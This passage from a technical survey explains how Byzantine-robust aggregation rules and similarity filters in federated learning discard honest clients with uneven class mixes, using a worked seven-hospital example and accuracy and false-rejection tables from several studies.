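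Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum and averages the k updates with the lowest scores. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) limits k to n − f − 2, which is four in the example. The three pneumonia updates take the first three places, and the other four updates tie for the fourth. The result is (0.75, 0.25, 0) or (0.75, 0, 0.25), so either flu or heart disease drops out of the round. At k = 7, Multi-Krum would be plain averaging. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it performs better, and that the paper's proof of Multi-Krum's robustness is the first. Its bounds on Multi-Krum's worst-case error are never worse than Krum's.

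The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each entry in the update separately. The seven hospitals' first entries are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the middle value is 0. The other two entries have even more zeros, so the combined update is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't change, although every hospital sent a useful update.

The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. It discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With one value cut at each end, the first entry keeps two ones and three zeros, and the others keep a single one each. The result is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), which is close to the average. Cutting two values at each end gives (0.33, 0, 0), which reduces the last two entries to zero, and cutting three gives the median. In a federation of four, cutting one value at each end already leaves only the two middle values, whose average is the median. Consistent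 with this, *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* found almost identical results for the trimmed mean and the median.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, whereas the average has the smallest total squared distance. Because the distances are not squared, a distant update pulls the geometric median no harder than a near one, which limits what an attacker can achieve with an enormous vector. In the example, the geometric median is about (0.65, 0.17, 0.17). There is no general formula for it, so the server approximates it by repeatedly averaging the updates, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the last estimate. Every honest client keeps some weight, but each pneumonia hospital gets about two and a half times as much as each of the others.

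| Rule | Result | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.43, 0.29, 0.29) | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.12 |
| Geometric median | (0.65, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.28 |
| Multi-Krum, four updates | (0.75, 0.25, 0) or (0.75, 0, 0.25) | 0.43 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0, 0) | 0.59 |
| Krum | (1, 0, 0) | 0.70 |

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes a standard that all five rules fail here. The error it allows a robust rule grows with the share of attackers and is zero when there are none, so the rule must then return the exact average. Multi-Krum can meet the standard by keeping every update, and the trimmed mean by cutting no values, but these settings turn off the rules' protection, so they help only if the server already knows that nobody is attacking.

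### Why the median loses classes that most clients lack

The output layer of a real classifier behaves similarly to the example, so the zero vector there isn't just a result of choosing round numbers. Suppose one of the model's features responds only to X-rays that show flu. Hospitals with flu patients increase the weight that connects this feature to the flu score. At all other hospitals the feature is always zero, so they leave the weight unchanged. If fewer than half of the hospitals have flu patients, the middle value of the hospitals' updates to this weight is zero, and the model never learns the connection.

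The median does no better on features that respond to several diseases. A client without flu patients lowers the flu weights for every feature that its own patients activate. If most clients have no flu patients, most of the values the server receives for these weights are negative, and so is the median. The flu hospitals send positive values, but these lie above the median, so their size does not affect it.

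The threshold of one half is hard for a class to meet. If there are ten equally common classes and each client holds two, about a fifth of the clients hold any given class, so every class falls below the threshold. A median rule then loses the upward push for all ten classes, so it can fail even when no class is rare overall.

The trimmed mean shrinks the update for a class that few clients hold. Suppose 20 of 100 clients hold flu, and the server cuts the 16 highest and 16 lowest values to withstand 16 attackers. For the feature that responds only to flu, the 16 highest values all come from flu clients, and the 16 lowest are zeros from the others. The server therefore discards the values from four fifths of the clients that hold flu and one fifth of those that don't. Flu clients now make up 4 of the remaining 68, or 6% instead of 20%, so the trimmed mean is less than a third of the true average.

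With real updates, a model trained with a median rule does learn something, because classes share features, batches add noise, and the network's earlier layers serve many classes at once. Noise can help a class that almost half of the clients hold, because the middle value will sometimes come from one of those clients.

### From one round to a biased model

Ignoring most clients for one round is not harmful in itself. Ordinary federated learning does this too, but it picks each round's clients at random, so over many rounds each is chosen about equally often. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a robust rule must both choose honest clients and choose each of them about equally often.

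They illustrate the problem with an odd number of honest clients that send +1 or −1. Suppose eleven of 21 clients send +1 and the other ten send −1. The average is 0.05, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1. If one client switches from +1 to −1, the average moves by less than 0.1, but the output of all three rules jumps to −1. The trimmed mean, which they don't include in this example, stays much closer to the average, returning 0.08 when it cuts four values from each end. The other three rules fail because they return the larger group's value, however small its lead.

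Bao and He call this selection bias, meaning that a rule uses some honest clients far more than others and so tilts the model towards those clients' classes. They plotted an example with a little noise, in which seven clients send updates near (1, 0) and five send updates near (0, 1). The average is near (0.58, 0.42), while Krum, the median and the geometric median all land near (1, 0). One group has a majority here, so the median doesn't return zero.

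Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, suggest that Krum may instead oscillate between groups of honest clients. That would be less harmful if Krum selected every group in turn, since the model could still learn all the classes over time. Whether this happens depends on how the updates change during training.

In the hospital example, Krum chooses a pneumonia hospital in every round, without oscillating, if the model is a very simple one that has only the output-layer biases described earlier and takes one gradient step per round. For a hospital with a single disease, the update is 1 for that disease and 0 for the others, minus the model's current probabilities. Every hospital subtracts the same probabilities, so training on pneumonia doesn't change the differences between hospitals or make a flu hospital's update more typical. The Krum scores therefore remain 4 and 6.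 As the model's probability for pneumonia rises towards 100%, the pneumonia hospitals' updates shrink to zero and training stops.

The other rules lead the same model to different predictions. With plain averaging, the predictions settle at the true shares of 43%, 29% and 29%. The trimmed mean gives similar values of 47%, 27% and 27%, while the geometric median gives 65%, 17% and 17%. Under the median, the model predicts one third for each disease, as an untrained model does, so it has learned nothing about how common they are.

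In a larger network, the classes' gradients change in length and direction during training, and batches add noise, so Krum may well switch between clients. But because each client keeps roughly the same mix of classes, the clients that are unusual in one round will mostly be unusual in later rounds. Krum's choice is therefore far from the random selection that makes partial participation harmless.

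Krum does better if some client holds every class. In the bias example with ten classes, a client that holds all ten in equal proportions is at a squared distance of 0.9 from each single-class client, while two clients with different single classes are at a squared distance of 2. Krum would normally choose the balanced client, whose data represent all the classes, though the model would still learn nothing from the other clients' records. How much Krum harms the model therefore depends on the clients with the most classes as well as on the average number of classes per client.

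Tripathi and colleagues also object to the geometric median because, with several groups of updates, it settles on a compromise that may match no client's direction. This can't be a fault in itself, because the plain average of class-restricted clients also matches no client, and it is the result the server wants. The geometric median is a problem because its compromise favours the largest group. If pneumonia hospitals made up more than about 46% of the federation and the rest were evenly divided between the other two diseases, the geometric median would be exactly (1, 0, 0), the same as Krum's output.

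### An experiment with common and rare digits

Karimireddy and colleagues tested three of the rules on MNIST with no attackers. They made each digit about half as common as the one before it, so the most common had roughly 500 times as many images as the rarest. They sorted the images by digit and cut the list into equal pieces, one for each of 20 clients (their appendix lists 24). About half of the clients held only the most common digit, while two or three clients held the seven rarest. They trained a small convolutional network for 4,500 steps with each of three random seeds.

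| Rule | Accuracy, IID clients | Accuracy, clients split by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |

Plain averaging lost no accuracy on the split data, so the data were sufficient to learn the task and the three robust rules caused the losses. With IID clients, all three were within about a point of plain averaging. In the same table, centred clipping, which shortens long updates instead of discarding them, matched plain averaging on the split data.

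The accuracies on the split data make the models look better than they are, because the test set had the same imbalance as the training set. About half of its images showed the most common digit, and about 87% showed one of the three most common. A model that recognised only those three digits would score about 87% here, but at most 30% on a test with equal numbers of each digit. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common classes.

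Krum's results varied much more between runs than the median's, with standard deviations of 4.75 and 0.05 points. Krum also learned more than the single digit that the bias-only model would predict. This may be because the cuts between clients' data didn't fall exactly between digits, so a few clients held two or more digits and their updates lay between those of the single-digit clients.

Some of the same researchers had earlier seen a similar failure with IID data when each client computed its gradient on one image at a time. Larger batches fixed that failure, but Karimireddy and colleagues note that they don't help when the data are split by class.

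### Equal classes and the recall of the worst one

Selection bias also appears when all classes are equally common. In the 2022 preprint of *BOBA*, Bao and He gave each client two sorted shards, with 100 clients for MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 160 for AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics. They trained a different small network on each dataset and averaged the results over ten runs. No client attacked, but they configured the server for 16 attackers on each image dataset and 60 on AG-News.

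Besides accuracy, they measured the maximum recall drop. A class's recall is the share of its test examples that the model labels correctly. For each class, they compared recall under a robust rule with recall under plain averaging without attackers, and reported the largest drop.

| Rule | MNIST accuracy | Maximum recall drop | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Maximum recall drop | AG-News accuracy | Maximum recall drop |
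|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.7% | – | 70.2% | – | 88.3% | – |
| Geometric median | 90.2% | 6.1 | 69.9% | 4.1 | 88.3% | 0.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3% | 20.1 | 69.7% | 9.4 | 88.0% | 5.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7% | 72.3 | 29.8% | 79.2 | 87.0% | 5.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.7% | 75.4 | 19.7% | 81.4 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| Krum | 42.4% | 93.9 | 32.6% | 80.8 | 65.6% | 89.9 |

Krum lost more than half the accuracy on both image datasets. Its recall drop of 93.9 points on MNIST means at least one digit went from being recognized almost always to almost never. The coordinate-wise median did better than Krum on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10, so neither is reliably the safer choice.

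Multi-Krum's results on MNIST show why accuracy alone is a poor test. Its accuracy was only 1.4 points below that of averaging, which most papers would report as a minor loss, but the recall of one digit fell by 20.1 points. A fall of that size in one of ten classes should lower overall accuracy by about 2 points, so the other digits must have gained slightly on balance. We would expect this from selection bias, because the model becomes better at the classes of the clients that the rule keeps.

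This can happen because Multi-Krum, when set up for 16 attackers, normally leaves out at least 16 of the 100 clients in each round, and only about 20 clients hold any one digit. If many of the excluded clients hold the same digit, that digit loses most of its training data, while overall accuracy hardly changes. For a hospital network, a 20-point fall in recall for one disease could matter far more than overall accuracy.

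The news results fit the threshold of one half. With two shards per client and four topics, about 44% of clients hold any given topic, compared with about 19% for a digit. The median was 5.4 points below averaging on the news and 26 points below it on MNIST. The model and the kind of data also differed between the tasks, which may have contributed to the gap. Krum did badly on all three datasets, as one would expect of a rule that uses a single client's update.

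The geometric median does almost no harm in this table, although it lost 16 points in the experiment with common and rare digits. The difference is probably due to the number of clients per class. When every class has about the same number, the clients' updates are spread fairly evenly around their average, so the geometric median lands close to it. When about half of the clients hold the same digit, their updates pull the median towards them. An equal split therefore favours the geometric median, but real federations are closer to the unequal case, because some diseases or species have many more clients than others.

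### Newer results with local training

Kritharakis and colleagues report more recent results from a federation of ten clients, which trained on their own data with the Adam optimizer and sent in their updated models. The data followed Dirichlet splits at alpha 0.1 (about 1.8 effective classes per client) and alpha 1 (about 5.5). Training lasted 50 rounds, and the accuracies are averages from the tenth round onwards. The paper gives three sets of results without attackers, one beside each number of attackers it tests, and the table below averages the three.

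| Rule | CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1 | CIFAR-10, alpha 1 | FMNIST, alpha 0.1 | FMNIST, alpha 1 | MNIST, alpha 0.1 | MNIST, alpha 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.3% | 65.0% | 82.7% | 88.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.4% | 64.2% | 80.1% | 88.5% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.5% | 63.9% | 77.1% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 98.1% |
| Krum | 19.7% | 44.0% | 19.9% | 76.9% | 32.1% | 92.2% |

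Krum's accuracy also collapsed here. At alpha 0.1 it reached about 20% on both CIFAR-10 and FMNIST, the same as a model that recognises only two of the ten classes. This makes sense because Krum selects one client's locally trained model, and the typical client had about two classes. At alpha 1, where some clients hold most of the classes, accuracy fell much less, though still by 21 points on CIFAR-10.

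The median and the trimmed mean did far better than in Bao and He's experiment. At alpha 0.1, the median lost about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and almost 6 on FMNIST, and at alpha 1 it lost hardly anything. Alpha 0.1 restricts clients about as much as two shards do, so the severity of the split can't explain the difference. But the Dirichlet clients often have a few examples of their rarer classes, and they trained for many steps between rounds. Training for many steps gives the updates more in common in the IID case, and it might do so here for the parts of the network that serve all classes. The number of clients and the training algorithm also differ, and neither study varies these factors one at a time. The loss from using the median without attackers may therefore be anything from negligible to severe, and a server operator would have to measure it on a similar federation.

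The paper doesn't give recall by class, so the accuracy figures in this table may also obscure losses in individual classes. With ten equally common classes, the median's 5.6-point drop in accuracy on FMNIST could mean that every class lost a little recall or that one class lost 56 points.

The table omits Multi-Krum because its results provide little evidence about selection bias. Kritharakis and colleagues set it to keep as many updates as there are honest clients. With no attackers, it would keep all ten and so become plain averaging, and its accuracy was about the same as plain averaging's in nearly every case. A real server doesn't know how many clients are honest. If it prepares for attackers who aren't there, as the server in Bao and He's experiment did, it rejects honest clients.

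All the networks in these experiments are small, with at most a handful of layers, so the percentages may not carry over to large models. The calculation for the output layer doesn't depend on the size of the network beneath it, so a client with few classes skews that layer in the same way in a large model. The other layers might be less affected. When Karimireddy and colleagues widened their MNIST network, the honest clients' gradients differed less from their average, relative to the average's length. That should make it easier for any rule to produce a result close to the average. However, they measured this with attackers present, with the geometric median as the underlying rule, and only on a classifier of handwritten digits.

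## How similarity filters reject honest clients, and how often

In many defences, the server scores every client's update, discards those that fail a test, and averages the rest. Most of these filters score an update by its similarity to a reference, such as an update the server computed itself, the largest group of clients, or the round's median. Because the filter accepts or rejects each update, researchers can count its mistakes. The false rejection rate is the share of honest updates it discards.

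### Agreement with the server's own update

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server a small, correctly labelled "root dataset", usually of 100 examples. In each round, the server trains the current model on this dataset, just as a client would, and uses the resulting update as a reference. Each client's weight is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, or zero if that is negative. Before averaging, the server scales all updates to the length of the reference, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a very large one.

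The threshold is a cosine of zero, which is a right angle, and a client just above it gets little weight. A client with a cosine of 0.1 gets a fifth of the weight of one with a cosine of 0.5. As the bias example showed, honest clients with different classes often have cosines near or below zero.

In the earlier example, three of the seven hospitals have only pneumonia cases, two have only heart disease and two have only flu, and the model has only output-layer biases. Suppose the root dataset has the same 3:2:2 mix. At the start, the model gives each disease a probability of one third, so the reference update raises the bias for pneumonia slightly and lowers the other two. The pneumonia hospitals' updates have a cosine of 1 with this reference and the other four hospitals' updates have a cosine of −0.5, so FLTrust rejects those four, although the hospitals are honest.

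In this model the mistake corrects itself. Once the predicted probability of pneumonia passes its true share of 43%, the reference update starts to lower that probability, so FLTrust accepts the heart and flu hospitals and rejects the pneumonia hospitals. The predictions stay near the true mix even though FLTrust rejects several honest hospitals in every round. Krum did not correct the mistake in the same example because it had no outside reference.

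The correction pulls the model towards the root dataset's class mix, so the mix has to be right. Cao and colleagues tested root datasets in which one class was too common. In their skewed splits, half of a typical client's data came from one class and the rest from the other nine, giving about 3.6 effective classes. This is a mild test because every client has examples of every class. The table gives error rates without attackers.

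| Share of root examples from one class | MNIST, IID clients | MNIST, skewed clients | CIFAR-10, skewed clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 4% | 5% | 18% |
| 40% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 60% | 5% | 8% | 21% |
| 80% | 5% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 34% | 80% | 90% |

Plain averaging had error rates of 4%, 4% and 16%, so FLTrust lost little accuracy with a balanced root dataset. It also tolerated a moderate imbalance. But on CIFAR-10, when one class made up 80% of the root dataset, its error was 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. On MNIST, the same imbalance did more harm when the clients' data was skewed. The bias example suggests a reason. If the root dataset contains too much of one class, every client with less than a tenth of its own data in that class starts with a negative cosine in the biases.

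### Keeping one group of clients

*FLAME* (2021) describes a way to filter out backdoor attacks without any data at the server. The server computes the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of clients' models. It then runs HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and marks the rest as outliers. It accepts only a group containing more than half of the clients and discards the others. To weaken backdoors that got through, it then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length and adds random noise to the average.

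How far a client may differ from the others under FLAME depends on how tightly the majority clusters, because FLAME has no fixed cosine threshold. Suppose six of ten hospitals treat only pneumonia and the other four treat various other diseases. The six pneumonia models form a dense group of exactly the minimum size, so FLAME can discard the other four. If no disease has a majority, the accepted group has to combine several diseases, and which ones it includes depends on small differences in distance.

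Earlier clustering defences split the updates into two groups and always removed the smaller one. *FLAME* criticises them because they can remove many honest models when nobody attacks. Its own method does not have to remove any, but it still relies on honest clients forming one group. When they form several, it can also remove honest models.

LFighter is a clustering defence against label flipping, in which attackers train on false labels. It uses only the output layer. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the reasoning. If attackers relabel pneumonia as flu, their training conflicts with that of honest clients mainly in the weights for those two classes. The gradients for the two classes should therefore separate attackers from honest clients better than the whole update or the whole output layer, which contains much that is unrelated to the attack.

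The output layer is also where honest clients with different classes differ most. An attacking hospital that labels all its pneumonia X-rays as flu raises the flu bias and lowers the pneumonia bias. An honest hospital with only flu patients changes the biases in the same way, because the change depends on the labels and the model's predictions but not directly on the images. The two hospitals' updates differ only in the weights, where the attacker connects the flu score to the features of pneumonia X-rays. A filter has to detect this difference among all the others that uneven class mixes create.

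### Agreement with the median update

A server without its own data can also use the coordinate-wise median of the round's updates as its reference. A minority of attackers can't easily move the median. But the median loses the upward push for every class that fewer than half of the clients hold, so the reference is distorted when each client holds only some classes.

In an untrained model with ten equally common classes, where each client holds two, about four fifths of the clients lower any given class's bias by 0.1, in units of the learning rate. The median update therefore lowers all ten biases by 0.1. Each honest client's bias changes add up to zero, so their inner product with the median, whose ten entries are equal, is also zero. Every honest client therefore has a cosine of exactly 0 with the median, and so does every label flipper, whose changes also add up to zero. A filter that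 compared only the biases and required a cosine of 0.1 would reject all of them. In a whole network, the parts of the update that honest clients share raise their cosines above zero, but by less when the clients' classes overlap less.

The server can instead set the threshold by how much the clients' cosines vary. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested such a check on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of which flipped labels. They computed the cosine between each client's last-layer update and the median of all last-layer updates. The server flagged a client if its cosine was more than three robust standard deviations below the median cosine, and excluded it after six flags.

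At alpha 1, the check on its own excluded every attacker and no honest clients. At alpha 0.1, it excluded 3% of the honest clients but only 4% of the attackers, because the honest clients' cosine similarities had spread out so far that almost no attacker stood out. A threshold that widens with this spread excludes fewer honest clients with unusual classes, but also fewer attackers.

### Suspicion of clients that are too alike

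FoolsGold targets Sybil attacks, in which one attacker runs many clients that all push the model in the same direction. The server keeps a record of each client's past updates and gives less weight to clients whose records are too similar, whereas most filters reject clients that are too different. Uneven data help FoolsGold because honest clients with different classes send different updates. It is therefore least likely to penalize the only hospital with examples of a disease, which a distance-based filter would probably reject.

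To FoolsGold, honest clients with the same classes look like Sybils. If 100 clients each hold two of ten classes at random, about 89% of them share their exact pair with at least one other client. With 20 clients, 35% do. Accumulating past updates probably makes the problem worse, because sampling noise averages out over the rounds while the class mix stays the same. With IID data every honest client has the same mix, so FoolsGold suits federations whose clients hold different classes.

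Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, combine both kinds of suspicion in a rule they call ProDiGy. It gives each client two scores and multiplies them:

- The closeness score is high if the client's update is near the others. The server sorts the squared distances to the other clients, ignores the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest, adds up the rest, and takes one divided by the sum. Ignoring the nearest clients means that colluding attackers can't raise their scores by sending similar updates.
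- The dissimilarity score is low if the client and its f − 1 nearest neighbours are suspiciously alike. It is the standard deviation of this small group divided by the length of the group's average. A group of identical updates scores zero.

ProDiGy then discards the f clients with the lowest products and averages the others, using the products as weights.

In the seven-hospital example with f = 3, each of the three pneumonia hospitals has a neighbourhood of three identical updates, so its dissimilarity score is zero. A heart or flu hospital matches only one other hospital, so its neighbourhood includes a hospital with a different disease and its score is positive. ProDiGy therefore discards the three pneumonia hospitals and returns (0, 0.5, 0.5), whereas Krum returned pneumonia alone. Real updates contain noise and wouldn't score exactly zero, but an honest group of f or more similar clients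 is still at a disadvantage.

In experiments, ProDiGy resisted colluding attackers well. Ergisi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at alpha 0.1 with ten clients, three of them attackers, and several local steps per round. In their basic FedAvg setting, ProDiGy's accuracy was 61.5% under the worst of five attacks. None of the five rival defences exceeded 23.7% under its own worst attack, even with an extra step that mixed each update with its neighbours. In the attack that defeated most rivals, all attackers send the same slightly shifted version of the honest average, and ProDiGy's dissimilarity score penalises identical updates.

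Sign flipping is harder for ProDiGy. Each attacker computes its gradient on its own data and sends the negative, so attackers with different classes send different updates. With 20 clients, six of them flipping signs, ProDiGy's accuracy averaged 36.9% over three seeds, while the other methods averaged between 42.8% and 47.5%. Ergisi and colleagues looked at the distances between updates in one round and found that an attacker's update was closer to one honest client's update than a second honest client's was. Any threshold on distance from the first honest client that accepted the second would also accept the attacker.

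ProDiGy can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In the basic setting, it reached 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for plain averaging. When clients used momentum, which blends each new gradient with earlier ones, ProDiGy reached 66.2% and plain averaging 69.9%.

### An experiment that counted rejected updates

In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) measured how many honest updates a filter rejects as label skew grows. They divided 59,000 MNIST images among 50 clients using Dirichlet splits and gave the server another 1,000 images. In each of 100 rounds, ten randomly chosen clients made one pass over their data. In the runs with attackers, ten of the 50 clients relabelled every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. They repeated the experiment with five seeds. Within each seed, all methods used the same split, attackers and schedule of clients,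 so these can't explain the differences between methods.

An update had to pass two tests. For the accuracy test, the server applied each update to the model separately and measured the change in accuracy on its 1,000 images. It rejected an update if this change was more than 3.5 robust standard deviations below the round's median. Shrestha and Joshi chose not to require an improvement, because an honest client with few classes can lower overall accuracy when its update is applied alone and still contribute usefully to the average.

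The other test compares the update with the coordinate-wise median of the ten updates:

quality = (1 + cosine)/2 · exp(−max(0, r − 1.5))

Here r is the update's length divided by the median length, and the quality must be at least 0.55. An update no longer than 1.5 times the median therefore needs a cosine of at least 0.1. An update twice as long as the median needs a cosine of at least about 0.81, and one longer than 2.1 times the median fails whatever its direction. A client with many images takes more steps in one pass and so tends to send a longer update. The test could therefore reject honest clients for having a lot of data as well as for having unusual classes.

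Shrestha and Joshi combined the accepted updates in a trimmed mean, weighting each update by a trust score based on both tests and the client's record. For comparison, they also ran a version that used trust scores as weights but rejected no updates.

| | Alpha 0.5, no attackers | Alpha 0.5, 20% attackers | Alpha 0.1, 20% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest updates kept | 89.9% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
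| Attackers' updates kept | – | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy, plain averaging | 98.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy, trust weights only | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy, trust weights and screening | 98.5% | 98.4% | 95.3% |

At alpha 0.5, the filter rejected about one honest update in ten whether or not attackers were present. Honest clients therefore failed the tests mainly because they differed from each other, not because attackers had, for example, distorted the median. At alpha 0.1, the false rejection rate rose to 23.1%. Shrestha and Joshi didn't test alpha 0.1 without attackers, but the result at 0.5 suggests the rate would have been similar.

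Rejecting a tenth of the honest updates barely reduced accuracy on this easy task. At alpha 0.1, the version with screening finished about 1.2 points below the version with trust weights only, which let in every malicious update but gave it little influence. That gap is smaller than the spread between seeds, and it may not be due to screening, since the screened version also used a trimmed mean. Even so, the results show no sign that outright rejection improved the final model. Shrestha and Joshi instead see rejection as useful in systems that pay or credit clients for accepted updates, where the server needs to be able to refuse one.

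Judging clients over many rounds worked much better than judging one update at a time. By the end of training, the trust scores of attackers and honest clients did not overlap at alpha 0.5 and overlapped only slightly at alpha 0.1. A client took part in about 20 of the 100 rounds on average, so the server had far more evidence about each client than about any one update.

### How many rejections are wrong

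When most clients are honest, a filter with a low false rejection rate can still reject as many honest updates as malicious ones. An average round in this experiment had eight honest clients and two attackers. At alpha 0.1, the filter rejected 23.1% of honest updates and 88.6% of malicious ones. That is 8 × 0.231 = 1.85 honest updates and 2 × 0.886 = 1.77 malicious ones per round, so about half of all rejections were wrong.

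| | Honest updates rejected per round | Malicious updates rejected per round | Share of rejections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.5, 20% attackers | 0.78 | 1.92 | 29% |
| Alpha 0.1, 20% attackers | 1.85 | 1.77 | 51% |
| Alpha 0.5, no attackers | 1.01 | 0 | 100% |

The share depends heavily on how common attackers are. If p is the fraction of attackers, h the false rejection rate and d the detection rate, the share of wrong rejections is

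(1 − p) · h / ((1 − p) · h + p · d)

With the rates measured at alpha 0.1, 83% of rejections fall on honest clients if one client in twenty is an attacker, and 96% do if one in a hundred is. Attackers have to make up more than about 21% of the clients before most rejections are correct. The measured rates would probably change somewhat with the number of attackers, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that most rejections are wrong when attackers are rare.

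At alpha 0.1, the filter still cut the attackers' share of updates from 20% of those sent to 3.6% of those accepted. Filtering can therefore be worthwhile for protecting the model even when half the rejections are wrong, but a single rejection would be a poor basis for banning a client or withholding its pay.

### False rejection as the data become more skewed

Rahman and colleagues compared several filters on the CIFAR-10 federation of 20 clients described above. The eight attackers swapped labels in pairs, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. In this table, a rejected client is one with zero weight in the final round.

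| Filter | Honest rejected, IID | Honest rejected, alpha 1 | Honest rejected, alpha 0.1 | Attackers caught, IID | Attackers caught, alpha 1 | Attackers caught, alpha 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFighter | 0% | 8% | 28% | 100% | 46% | 21% |
| FLAME | 8% | 17% | – | 100% | 42% | – |
| Multi-Krum | 17% | 33% | – | 100% | 75% | – |
| FLTrust | 50% | 44% | 53% | 79% | 92% | 58% |

The percentages rest on three seeds with 12 honest clients each, so a single client changes a false rejection rate by almost three points. The trend for LFighter is still clear. It made no mistakes with IID data, but at alpha 0.1 it rejected a larger share of the honest clients than of the attackers. Two thirds of its rejections were wrong, and its accuracy was 41.6%, slightly below the 43.8% of plain averaging. That difference means little with three seeds, but LFighter clearly gave no useful protection at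 alpha 0.1.

Some of Multi-Krum's false rejections follow from its formula. With 20 clients and f = 8, the rates in the table match a rule that keeps n − f − 2 = 10 updates. There were 12 honest clients, so Multi-Krum had to reject two of them even when it caught every attacker, which gives the 17% in the IID column. At alpha 1, it accepted two attackers on average. As in any rule that keeps a fixed number of updates, each accepted attacker displaced an honest client, which doubled the false rejection rate to 33%.

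Surprisingly, FLTrust rejected half of the honest clients even with IID data, although Cao and colleagues attribute its good accuracy without attackers to its use of all clients' updates. On MNIST, its rejection rate was also 50% with IID data, and rose to 66% at alpha 1. One possible explanation for the high IID rate is that it was measured in the final round, when the model has learned most of what it can from honest data. Honest updates may then be mostly noise, so their cosine with the server's update is about as likely to be negative as positive.

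The rates also depend on implementation details. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which store running averages along with the trained weights. The reference code for FLTrust rescales both. When Rahman and colleagues rescaled only the trained weights, the false rejection rates on CIFAR-10 became 22% with IID data, 33% at alpha 1 and 17% at alpha 0.1, with no consistent trend.

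A high false rejection rate doesn't always mean low accuracy. At alpha 1, the reference version of FLTrust rejected 44% of the honest clients and reached 69.2% accuracy, while LFighter rejected 8% and reached 59.0%. LFighter accepted more than half of the attackers, and this did more damage than FLTrust's loss of honest clients. If FLTrust's rejections were partly random, they would also do less harm than rejecting the same clients every time.

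More skew doesn't always mean more false rejections. *PoCQ* (2026) compares three defences for federations without a central server. With no attackers, LBFL rejected 81% of honest updates at alpha 0.5 and 50% with IID data, while VBFL rejected 10% at alpha 0.5 and 40% with IID data. The paper's own method rejected at most 0.5% of honest updates in either case, but under attack at alpha 0.5 it caught only 39% of malicious updates on average.

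### Which clients lose their place

The damage from a false rejection depends on which other clients hold the same classes and on whether the filter keeps rejecting the same clients. If it rejected 23% of honest clients at random in each round, a disease that three hospitals treat would be missing from about 1% of rounds, and a disease that only one hospital treats would be missing from 23%. The model could probably still learn to recognize both diseases.

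The bias example suggests that filters will reject clients with uncommon classes. Suppose each client holds one of C classes, the model is untrained, and a fraction q of the clients hold class c. The inner product of such a client's bias update with the average of all updates is q − 1/C. This is negative whenever the class has fewer clients than the average class, and lowest for the rarest class. A filter that rejected clients whose bias updates had a negative cosine with the average would discard every client whose class is less common than average and keep the rest.

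There is little evidence from real filters. Shrestha and Joshi point out that their overall rates don't show which honest clients the filter rejected, or whether it rejected clients with very skewed or small datasets most often. Their 23% rejection rate could mean that each of the 40 honest clients lost about a quarter of its updates, or that about nine clients lost all of theirs and the others lost none. The final trust scores make the second possibility less likely, because honest clients who failed every round would probably have had scores closer to those of attackers.

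Rahman and colleagues show which clients suffer under a related filter that compares accuracies instead of updates. Each client reports how well the current model classifies its own data, and the server gradually lowers its trust in clients with low scores, because flipped labels make correct predictions look wrong. Under label skew, honest clients with difficult classes also report low scores, because a client's expected score is the average of the model's accuracy on each class, weighted by that class's share of the client's data. If the model recognises 90% of pneumonia cases and 50% of flu cases, an honest hospital with only flu cases reports about 50%, while one with only pneumonia cases reports about 90%.

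With no attackers, this filter excluded 16 of 20 honest clients at alpha 0.5 and an average of 18.3 at alpha 0.1. Accuracy at alpha 0.1 fell to 16.3%, compared with 57.6% for averaging with equal weights. The exclusions built up over successive rounds. This may be partly because excluding the flu hospitals makes the model worse at flu, which lowers the scores of the remaining clients with flu cases and leads to more exclusions. Limiting exclusions to eight clients raised accuracy only to 16.8%.

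Wrongful rejection is also a fairness problem. Huang and colleagues distinguish performance fairness, meaning that the model works equally well for all clients, from collaboration fairness, meaning that clients get proper credit for what they contribute. If a filter keeps rejecting a hospital, the model may perform poorly on that hospital's diseases, and the hospital may get no credit for its work. Dang and colleagues recommend that evaluations report disparities between clients. For filters, the most useful figure would be the false rejection rate for the holders of each class, which neither Shrestha and Joshi nor Rahman and colleagues report.

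### Declaring too many attackers

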